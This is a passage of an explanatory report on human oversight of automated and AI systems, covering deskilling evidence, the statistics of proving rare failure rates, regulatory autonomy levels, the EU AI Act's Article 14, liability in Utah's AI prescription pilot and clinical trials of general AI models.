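Relying on a machine may also weaken skills that people need when it is unavailable. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared roughly three months before the clinics introduced the software with three months after.

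| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

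This suggests deskilling, but the study was observational and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose by almost three-quarters. The doctors may have been busier, or their patients may have been different. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking for growths. Doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before.

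The last row of the table shows that doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, although randomised trials had found that such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Part of the fall may therefore come from the patients or the workload. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit, because doctors in them had already become worse at working without AI.

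Three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive because they were used to the software's prompts, which is close to what Budzyń and colleagues suggest. Inattention would still harm patients when the software was off, but it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

### The supervisor's dilemma

If a supervisor accepts everything the machine proposes, the supervision exists in name only. It costs money and makes someone responsible for decisions they don't really make. But if an employer removes the supervisor, nobody is left to catch a rare failure.

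Better automation can make human supervisors less careful. In a 2022 experiment cited by *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recruiters with high-quality AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI the researchers had deliberately degraded. The Army's training for Patriot crews encouraged similar trust in the software before the 2003 shootings.

It is hard to tell how often supervisors prevent disasters, because investigators write reports about crashes but few people record the times a pilot corrects the automation. Ordinary experiments are usually too small to include rare automation failures, so researchers have to stage failures to see how people respond.

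A human supervisor is most likely to make an automated system safer when they know something the machine doesn't, such as a patient's history, and have time to use it. They are least likely to help when they see the same information as the machine, have less time and are less accurate.

### Practice and simulators

Aviation's usual remedy is practice. In 2026 Ong, Merle and colleagues, in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, proposed adapting it to medicine. The group included doctors and flight-safety staff from Lufthansa. They suggest that:

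- Doctors do a minimum amount of work without AI, and hospitals measure how well they do it.
- Trainees learn to do the basic tasks themselves before they use AI.
- Doctors learn what AI can do and how it tends to fail.
- Doctors practise in simulations where the AI fails, and sometimes lose access to it without warning.
- Doctors understand the tools well enough to know when to stop using them.

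Pilots already do much of this. They fly by hand on some routine flights when conditions are easy, and Ong and colleagues cite a European requirement of 48 simulator hours every three years. The UK's diabetic eye screening programme regularly tests the people who grade its images, but few other doctors face such tests once they qualify. Ong and colleagues don't test their proposals, and they acknowledge that pilots still make mistakes with automation. In 2013 the crew of Asiana 214 failed to notice they had set the automatic throttle wrongly, and the aircraft became too slow to stay in the air.

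The Polish study is a reason for caution about relying on practice to preserve doctors' skills. After the software arrived, the doctors still did 47% of the colonoscopies in the study without it, probably far more than any minimum a hospital would set, yet their unaided detection rate fell. Either deskilling happened despite regular practice, or the decline had another cause and the study gives hospitals less reason to require practice.

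Simulators let people practise rare emergencies, but only those that someone has imagined. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. A simulation can also be too easy, as Boeing's tests of MCAS were. Bainbridge warned against making the real automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Hospitals could avoid this, and protect patients, by keeping the AI running in the background during an unannounced break in its assistance and showing its findings after the doctor has finished.

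### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is for people to reach their own conclusions before seeing the AI's. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) recommends this for engineers who list the ways a product could hurt someone. An engineer who starts from an AI's list tends to check its entries instead of looking for hazards it left out. Siddique estimates that this checking takes 60% to 70% of the effort. If the engineer and the AI work separately and then combine their lists, the AI cannot narrow the engineer's search.

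Suppose an engineer and an AI each find 70% of the hazards, and their misses are independent. Together they find 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%. If seeing the AI's list first cuts the engineer's chance of finding a hazard the AI missed from 70% to 40%, the total falls to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 82%. These numbers are invented, and Siddique's argument is also theoretical. In practice, people and AI often miss the same things, which makes the gain smaller.

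The evidence from radiology is not especially encouraging. In one part of their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had 35 radiologists assess each case unaided before seeing the AI's predictions, and found no evidence that reading order affected diagnostic quality. Reading the case first may prevent a doctor from simply copying the AI, but the doctor still has to combine the two opinions correctly. This approach also saves no labour, because a person does the whole task every time.

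### Dividing the cases

Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing cases between the AI and radiologists instead of having them work on the same cases together. The AI would decide the cases where its predictions are most reliable, and a radiologist would decide most of the others without seeing its prediction. They calculated the best division for one type of lung finding. Even when they assumed that missing a disease was extremely harmful, radiologists were involved in only 51% of cases. Compared with having radiologists read every case unaided, this division reduced the harm from wrong decisions and saved about half the cost of radiologists' time.

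The calculation used past cases, and no hospital tested the arrangement on patients. Other evidence is mixed. A 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, but it calls this finding exploratory. Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing between a human answer and an AI answer across 260 combinations of data and settings. Even the best rule for each combination did on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the human or always using the AI, whichever was better. The rules could not reliably detect when the AI was wrong.

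*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) helps explain the difficulty. It considers fixed rules that combine several probability estimates into one yes-or-no decision. It proves that such a rule is guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate source only if it essentially always follows the same source, except when another is completely certain. A hospital therefore needs evidence about its own doctors, software and patients before it can divide cases well. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) develops a method for this. Experts evaluate some of the AI's answers, and the organisation uses the results to release as many answers as it can within a set error rate.

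Dividing the cases between people and a machine doesn't solve the problem of rare failures, because nobody looks at the cases the machine decides. Random checks help only if the sample is large enough. Suppose software decides 10,000 cases a month and a new fault makes it wrong in one case in 1,000. A doctor who checks a random 5% sees 500 cases and has only a 39% chance of seeing at least one error.

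## Who decides that a machine may work without a person, and on what evidence?

Before a machine can decide cases alone, someone with authority has to accept that its serious errors will be rare enough. For airliners this is a regulator such as the FAA or EASA, and for robotaxis in California it is the Department of Motor Vehicles. Trading firms mostly approve their own programs, within limits set by the SEC. In US medicine, both the FDA and the states can claim authority, because the FDA regulates medical devices and the states license the people who practise medicine. A state office approved Utah's prescription pilot program, and *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) examines what role the FDA should have. For all of these authorities, the rarer an error is, the more cases it takes to show that it is rare.

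### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has a probability p of failing in each case. If the cases are independent, the probability that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough cases to bring that probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below a small value p, a tester needs about 3/p cases without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n cases without a failure, the tester can say with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n.

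| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1.2% | 250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A machine that handles 250 cases without a failure may have a true failure rate far below 1.2%, but 250 cases are too few to show it. One failure among them would raise the upper limit on that rate to about 1.9%.

Aviation regulators generally want a system failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would have to fly for about 750 years without such a failure to show this with 95% confidence.

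### How many miles must a driverless car drive?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the US research institute RAND Corporation, is the best-known early use of this reasoning for driverless cars. It uses the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

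Real cars will eventually be in a fatal crash, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed when failures occur. The table gives their results in miles, and its headings give the rate for human drivers per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
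| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances in the last row give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5% better than people, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles of driving.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and that conclusion has held up well. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles exceed every distance in the last two columns. That is enough to make its comparison of injuries informative, but far too little to compare deaths reliably. Waymo also covered much of that distance while carrying paying passengers, so the public took part in producing the evidence.

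Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in a mailing-list exchange in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), points out that the calculation assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same. This assumption favours the developer. Strictly, a tester should start counting again after every software update that could affect safety, and whenever the cars move from city streets to freeways. Few developers could realistically do that. In practice they argue that an update changed little, but they need evidence for that too.

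### Ways to need fewer cases

Strigini also notes that the long wait applies when accident-free driving is the only evidence. Other evidence can shorten it, but each kind adds assumptions.

Simulation lets testers stage rare events instead of waiting for them. Suppose a dangerous equipment fault occurs once in 10,000 flight hours, and an automatic system handles 1,000 simulated faults correctly. By the rule of three, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 0.3% of such faults, or less than once in about 3.3 million flight hours if every failure causes an accident. Ordinary flight would take about 10 million hours to provide the same evidence. But the result depends on the accuracy of the simulator and the estimated fault rate, and it doesn't cover faults that nobody thought to simulate.

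Engineers can also combine systems that fail independently. Two systems that each fail once in 32,000 hours would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and each would need only about 96,000 hours of testing without a failure. This is a large part of how airliners meet targets that no one could test directly. It works only if no single cause disables both systems. Two AI models trained on similar data may well make the same error on an unusual case.

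In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) applies this reasoning to a person and an AI system. Radpour objects to a laboratory safety benchmark that treats AI models as unsafe if they recognise fewer than 70% of hazards. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI system notices 70%, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 6%. A tired researcher who notices half the hazards would miss 15% with the system's help, instead of 50%. These figures are illustrative, and people and AI often miss the same things. Even if their misses are independent, the argument supports approving the AI system only as an assistant, because without the person it would miss 30% of hazards.

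Staged release starts with close human review and relaxes it as evidence accumulates. Utah first planned to review 250 prescription renewals before they took effect and another 1,000 afterwards. If every case were faultless, the statistical upper limit on the error rate could fall from 1.2% after the first 250 to 0.24% after all 1,250. This relies on reviewers recognising errors, later patients resembling the early ones, and early mistakes doing limited harm. It also needs an authority willing to reverse a decision, as California did when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

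Reviewing a system's decisions during live use can also correct its developer's own estimate. Doctronic said its software matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, according to Fortune (2026). In the pilot's first five months, reviewing doctors initially agreed with only 91% of the renewals it recommended, although the two figures may measure agreement differently. Even 99.2% agreement would leave 8,000 disagreements in a million decisions, and John Whyte of the American Medical Association warned in the same article that a small error rate can still cause real harm at scale.

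Comparing a machine with people sets a relative target for its error rate instead of an absolute one. The comparison is most useful when people make the error fairly often and the machine makes it much less often, because a large difference can be detected in fewer cases. It assumes that the human rate is known and that people and machines face the same cases. Kalra and Paddock warn against treating either crash reports or the human driving record as a fixed standard. Drivers may fail to report about 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars protected people better in crashes. A driverless car that matched the 1994 rate would have been 59% more deadly than the average car in 2013.

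Regulators can also accept a machine that is slightly worse than people, or one that testers have shown is not much worse. The Swedish mammography trial used this kind of test, designed to rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. It is easier to pass than a test of whether the machine is better than people, and choosing the margin means judging how much extra harm the other benefits would justify.

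### How regulators grade autonomy

The evidence a regulator needs depends on how much the machine may do without a person. EASA sorts AI systems for aviation into three levels, each with two parts:

| Level | What the AI system does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions that a person directs | Full |
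| 2B | Decides and acts while a person supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts a person when necessary | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

The traffic software that the FAA introduced in 2026 would be at about level 1B. An airliner that could finish a flight alone after its only pilot collapsed would need to reach level 3. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed guidance for trustworthy AI. The guidance covers only levels 1 and 2, so a manufacturer that wants approval at level 3 has no settled list yet of what it must prove.

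Functional safety engineers, who design equipment such as emergency shutdowns, use a different scale from TR 5469, a 2024 technical report by two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. Its six usage levels run from A1 to D (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*). At A1, the AI system is part of the safety system and can make decisions automatically. At D, engineers have separated it so well that it cannot affect the safety function. TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can use existing safety standards to develop and check class I, but only partly for class II and not at all for class III.

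Flehmig and colleagues designed a level D system for refuelling ships with hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, the AI system forecasts where the gas will spread so that operators can act early. A conventional controller shuts everything down when the concentration reaches the point at which hydrogen can burn. A wrong forecast might cause a needless interruption or delay the operators' response, but it can't prevent the shutdown. The developer therefore doesn't have to prove that the AI system almost never fails.

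The same system can rank very differently on the two scales. A program that recommends whether to shut down a plant leaves the person with full authority, which is EASA's level 1B, but it may still be part of the safety function if the operator has no other way to detect the danger. TR 5469 is guidance, so a product cannot pass or fail it. ISO and IEC are still drafting a fuller specification, TS 22440. Until they finish, engineers who want to use modern AI in safety functions have few agreed methods for showing that it is safe enough, which is a strong reason to keep it out of those functions.

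### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest legal requirement for human oversight. Article 14 requires developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for faults, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. According to the rest of the provision, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, they must also be able to ignore or reverse the output, and to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

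Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Human oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. One person who monitors a thousand automatic decisions and can stop them might be enough, much as under the Pentagon's directive. Requiring overseers to be aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since even experienced radiologists accepted wrong answers they believed came from an AI.

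These duties are not yet in force. Developers of high-risk systems originally had to comply from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) enacted it in July. It gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons. The position now differs by field:

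| Field | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals, and other uses on the Act's own high-risk list | From 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices and lifts, where the AI is high-risk | From 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft, trains and cars | Not directly; lawmakers are to bring similar requirements into each sector's own rules |
| Share trading | Not on the high-risk list |
| Purely military systems | Outside the Act |

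In aviation, the European Commission must take the EU AI Act's requirements "into account" when it writes rules for AI safety components, which leaves room to adapt them. Adapting the stop-button requirement makes sense because an airliner cannot safely halt in flight.

The amendments also created or clarified two exceptions. The Commission can limit Article 14 and related duties for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection. And if a system is on the market before its deadline, both existing and new units of that model can generally stay on the market without complying until the design changes significantly. Medical AI that reports on scans without a person could therefore remain outside Article 14 after August 2028, though developers who update their software often may find it hard to argue that the design has not changed significantly.

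### Who pays when the machine is wrong?

A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for the harm it causes, as Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) explains. The doctor holds the licence and could have refused to sign. Courts have an established test for such cases: whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. If software recommended the prescription, its developer can argue that the software only advised and a qualified person decided. An employer's time limit, such as ten seconds per review, does not by itself reduce the doctor's responsibility.

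In a 2019 article, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. She named this problem the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a television programme on a phone. Uber had recently cut the staff in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to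 endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez was plainly at fault, but the case still fits Elish's argument because Uber had designed a job that consisted mostly of waiting, had removed the colleague who might have noticed the phone, and faced no criminal penalty. Blame doesn't always fall on the operator, however. The Paris Court of Appeal held Air France and Airbus solely responsible for the loss of Air France 447. Elish's concept describes how responsibility can shift but doesn't measure how often it does.

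When no professional reviews the case, the developer becomes the obvious party to blame. According to Fortune, Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance for its AI, which it says holds the software to the same legal standard as a doctor. In principle, this gives a patient someone to claim against and an insurer a reason to examine the evidence. If a serious error costs $500,000 and happens once in a million renewals, the expected cost is 50 cents per renewal. If it happens once in 100,000, the expected cost is $5, more than the $4 Doctronic charged at launch. An insurer would want to know which error rate is right, but 250 cases are too few to show that.

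Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, is less sure that patients have this protection. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) takes the pilot's purpose seriously, because many patients struggle to see a doctor and many long-term prescriptions hardly change. But the company's terms of service disclaim liability for harm, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Insurance pays for what the company legally owes, so a valid disclaimer could leave the policy with little to cover. Mello told Marketplace that courts have not settled whether an AI company has a doctor's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Utah also agreed not to enforce certain rules during the pilot, including those on unprofessional conduct, provided the company keeps to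 its contract.

Mello also criticised how little information about the software's performance was available before launch, and the lack of a plan for an independent evaluation, though Utah has since started one. TechTarget reports a further worry about "scope creep", in which the developer of a system that an institution has already accepted may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than at first. This is the legal counterpart of Strigini's point about unchanging systems. And if patients no longer visit a doctor for renewals, doctors lose a chance to offer preventive care, a loss that counting prescribing errors would not reveal.

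*Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, by the law firm Quarles, asks whether laws that define a "prescriber" exclude AI unless a legislature changes them, and what a pharmacist must check when no human made the decision. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that the insurance arrangement may influence how courts and regulators assign responsibility. If so, a contract between one state and one company could help set the standard for responsibility before any court or legislature has considered it.

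### Do the rules protect jobs or the public?

Professions have an interest in rules that require employing their members. Having an idle fourth crew member on American Airlines' early jets protected a job, not the passengers. Doctors' objections to the Utah pilot program could have a similar motive. The Next Web (2026) argues that the concern about safeguards can be separated from this "guild interest". It also argues that the other side has an interest, because the state office that approved the program has the task of encouraging AI. These interests are reasons to examine both sides' arguments closely, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

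Whether a machine may work without a person depends partly on how authorities write the rule. Some rules require a result, such as an equivalent level of safety, and a machine can meet them if the evidence is good enough. Others require a person, such as two pilots or a licensed prescriber, and a machine cannot meet them, however strong the evidence, until someone changes the rule. The two-pilot rule has a strong safety case, since the 2025 study for EASA found no adequate replacement for the second pilot. A state law that required a human to sign every prescription renewal would be harder to defend if doctors sign most of them without contacting the patient.

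A standard for results can in practice reserve a job for people if nobody can collect the evidence it requires. A regulator that insisted on 3 billion hours of flawless operation would be setting such a standard, and people don't have to meet it before they start work. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach a flawed playbook. In TechTarget's account, Bressman proposes licensing AI systems against common standards, much as states license clinicians. That would give developers a test they could pass. But a doctor's examination works partly because people who can answer its questions usually have the other abilities the job requires, and an AI system may pass it without having those abilities.

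Delaying a safe machine can also lead to deaths. Kalra and Paddock point out that a test can wrongly fail a safe machine as well as wrongly pass a dangerous one. About 32,700 people died on US roads in 2013. Replacing all human drivers with driverless cars would have prevented about 6,500 deaths a year if the cars' death rate were 20% lower than the human one, or added as many if it were 20% higher. Kalra and Paddock propose that regulators collect evidence through pilot programs, review it on a schedule and change the rules accordingly. This works only if the reviewer can refuse approval. A professional board may be too reluctant to approve a machine, and an office whose job is to promote AI may be too willing. The 1981 task force on airline crews came closer to a fair arrangement because it had members from outside the airlines and unions, held public hearings and published its verdict.

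## Does experience with older automation hold for today's general AI models?

Most of the machines described so far do one job. An autopilot can't read a scan, and software that clears normal X-rays can't renew a prescription. General AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can attempt almost any task that people can describe in words or show in pictures. The history of automation may therefore be a poor guide to their effects. The argument runs as follows:

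1. Employers and regulators kept people because narrow machines failed on cases their designers had not foreseen.
2. General models can handle many of those cases.
3. The main reason for keeping people is therefore getting weaker.

### Why people stayed

Unforeseen cases were certainly one reason. Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added decision trees to its records system to remind staff of the guidelines for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that compliance with the guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. But the decision trees covered too few of the situations staff met each day, so they did little to improve diagnosis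 in general.

People also kept their jobs for reasons that had little to do with unusual cases. Lift passengers were nervous about riding without an operator, pilots checked each other's work, and demand for scans grew. AI that handles unusual cases better would therefore remove only some of the reasons for keeping people in these jobs.

### Diagnosis on test cases

Medicine offers some of the best evidence on whether general models can handle unfamiliar cases. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into an interactive test. The doctor or AI system starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model supplies each result only on request.

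The Microsoft researchers also built MAI-DxO, a system in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests that would reveal little.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 | 49% | $2,745 |
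| o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 80% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, at its most accurate | 85.5% | $7,184 |

These results support the claim that general models can handle cases nobody prepared them for. The diseases came from across medicine, and the system did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which the journal published after the models' training data ended.

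The comparison with physicians is less fair. All 21 were generalists, and the researchers barred them from looking anything up so they couldn't find the published answers. In ordinary practice, they could have consulted a colleague or referred the patient to a specialist. None of the patients in the test was healthy, so a system that suspected a rare disease in everyone would not have been penalized for false alarms.

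Google's medical system, AMIE, interviews patients by text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a version that questioned the patient but left all individual advice to a physician, who reviewed its proposed diagnosis and plan. In 60 simulated scenarios, it produced better diagnoses and plans than clinicians working under the same rules. It scored 64% for asking about warning symptoms, against 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. A hospital could save doctors' time this way, but if the system misses warning symptoms, the reviewing physician has incomplete notes. Utah's prescription reviews have the same weakness.

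### Trials with real patients

Between April and November 2025, 100 patients at a Boston clinic talked to AMIE, a conversational diagnostic AI, before an urgent-care appointment. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* that a physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. By the rule of three, the rate of conversations that need stopping is below about 3% with 95% confidence, which is reassuring for a first trial but far from enough to justify removing the physician.

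For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, but its first choice was right in only 56%. Reviewers who didn't know which answers came from AMIE rated its diagnoses and plans about as highly as the clinicians' overall, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value. The clinicians had the advantage of seeing the patient in person or by video, and many had also read AMIE's conversation. The study excluded emergencies, mental health problems and known pregnancies, which include some of the cases where a mistake would matter most.

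Penda has tested a general model as an assistant on many more patients. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check clinical officers' notes while they work. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one must be read before the clinician can continue. Korom and colleagues, who work for Penda, OpenAI and the Nairobi county government, studied 39,849 visits. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

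A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better with the tool. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. The paper was published on 26 June 2026, according to the NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

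Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Any benefit was therefore too small or too uncertain for the trial to confirm, although clinicians with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans. Failure was rare in both groups, so there was little room for improvement.

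Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The tool cost four US cents per patient and did not save time. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so the trial gives Penda no reason to employ fewer clinicians.

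Michigan Public (2026) describes a case that shows how a clinician and an AI tool can divide the work. A clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits the tool, AI Consult, with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. AI Consult could help only because Njeri had examined the child.

None of these trials let a general model treat real patients alone, and they used models that are now well behind the best. The Penda trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and appeared almost a year later, so its results are strong evidence about GPT-4o but much weaker evidence about the models a clinic could buy today.

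### How fast models are improving

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

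The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When researchers introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for the previous version and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Models do less well on tasks that are hard to check. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also do less well on everyday work than on METR's benchmark. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks of that length without help in October 2026,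 up from 23% in March. In METR's tests, the best models succeed half the time on 27-hour tasks.

### From half to nearly always

A 50% success rate can be very useful in software, where a programmer can test the result and discard the failures. A freelance client can likewise reject a poor design. In safety-critical work, a failure may harm someone before anyone can reject it. METR's tasks also differ from such work in that few of them penalize mistakes. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes this limitation from METR's own paper.

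A simple model shows how far 50% is from a safety-critical standard. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. If its time horizon is H hours, its chance of completing a task of t hours is

0.5^(t/H)

With a horizon of 27 hours, the model would complete 97.5% of one-hour tasks and fail about one in 40. The table shows the horizons it would need for higher success rates, and how long it would take to reach them if the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months.

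| Success rate on one-hour tasks | Horizon needed | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 hours | 5 months |
| 99.9% | 690 hours | 17 months |
| 99.999% | 69,000 hours | 41 months |

On these assumptions, a model could go from failing one task in 40 to failing one in 100,000 in about three and a half years. That might be good enough for some medical decisions, though it would be 10,000 times worse than the one-in-a-billion standard for aircraft systems.

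Actual progress could be slower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not give horizons for 99% success, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short. METR expects these horizons to follow a similar trend. However, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real work tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time has grown much more slowly than METR's chart implies.

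Higher reliability would weaken the case for human review, because when a model fails only once in 100,000 tasks, even a careful reviewer may introduce more errors than they correct. A regulator would still need about 300,000 cases without a failure to confirm that rate, but this is feasible in common kinds of work. Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day, so they would reach 300,000 in about ten months. The model would have to stay the same during that time, and someone would have to recognise its errors.

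### One model, many copies

General models rarely stay the same for that long. Halfway through the Boston trial, AMIE became too slow, so the researchers replaced its underlying model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, and the change was probably harmless. But if an approval had been based on 50 conversations, it would have covered a system that no longer existed. Penda designed AI Consult to make its model easy to replace. Even a product's name may not identify the model that answers. Anthropic, for example, automatically sends many biology questions put to Claude Fable 5.2 to a less capable model. A regulator could require a hospital to use a fixed version, but the hospital would then miss improvements that might save lives.

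Copies of a model also tend to fail on the same tasks. METR ran GPT-5 several times on tasks close to its time horizon. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a hospital runs such a model three times and somehow always recognises a correct answer. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all three would fail in 12.5% of cases. With METR's pattern, and a 50% chance on the mixed third, they would all fail in

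1/3 + 1/3 × 1/8 = 37.5%

A second copy of the same model is therefore a poor substitute for a second pilot. Models from different companies may provide a better check, but only if they fail on different cases.

Every copy of an AI model can also become unavailable at once. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and restored it in July. A clinic that relied on either model would have needed staff who could work without it, or a backup model that the clinic had already tested. People can also stop work together, as New York's lift operators did in 1945, but a fault or a government order cannot make every doctor in a country unavailable overnight.

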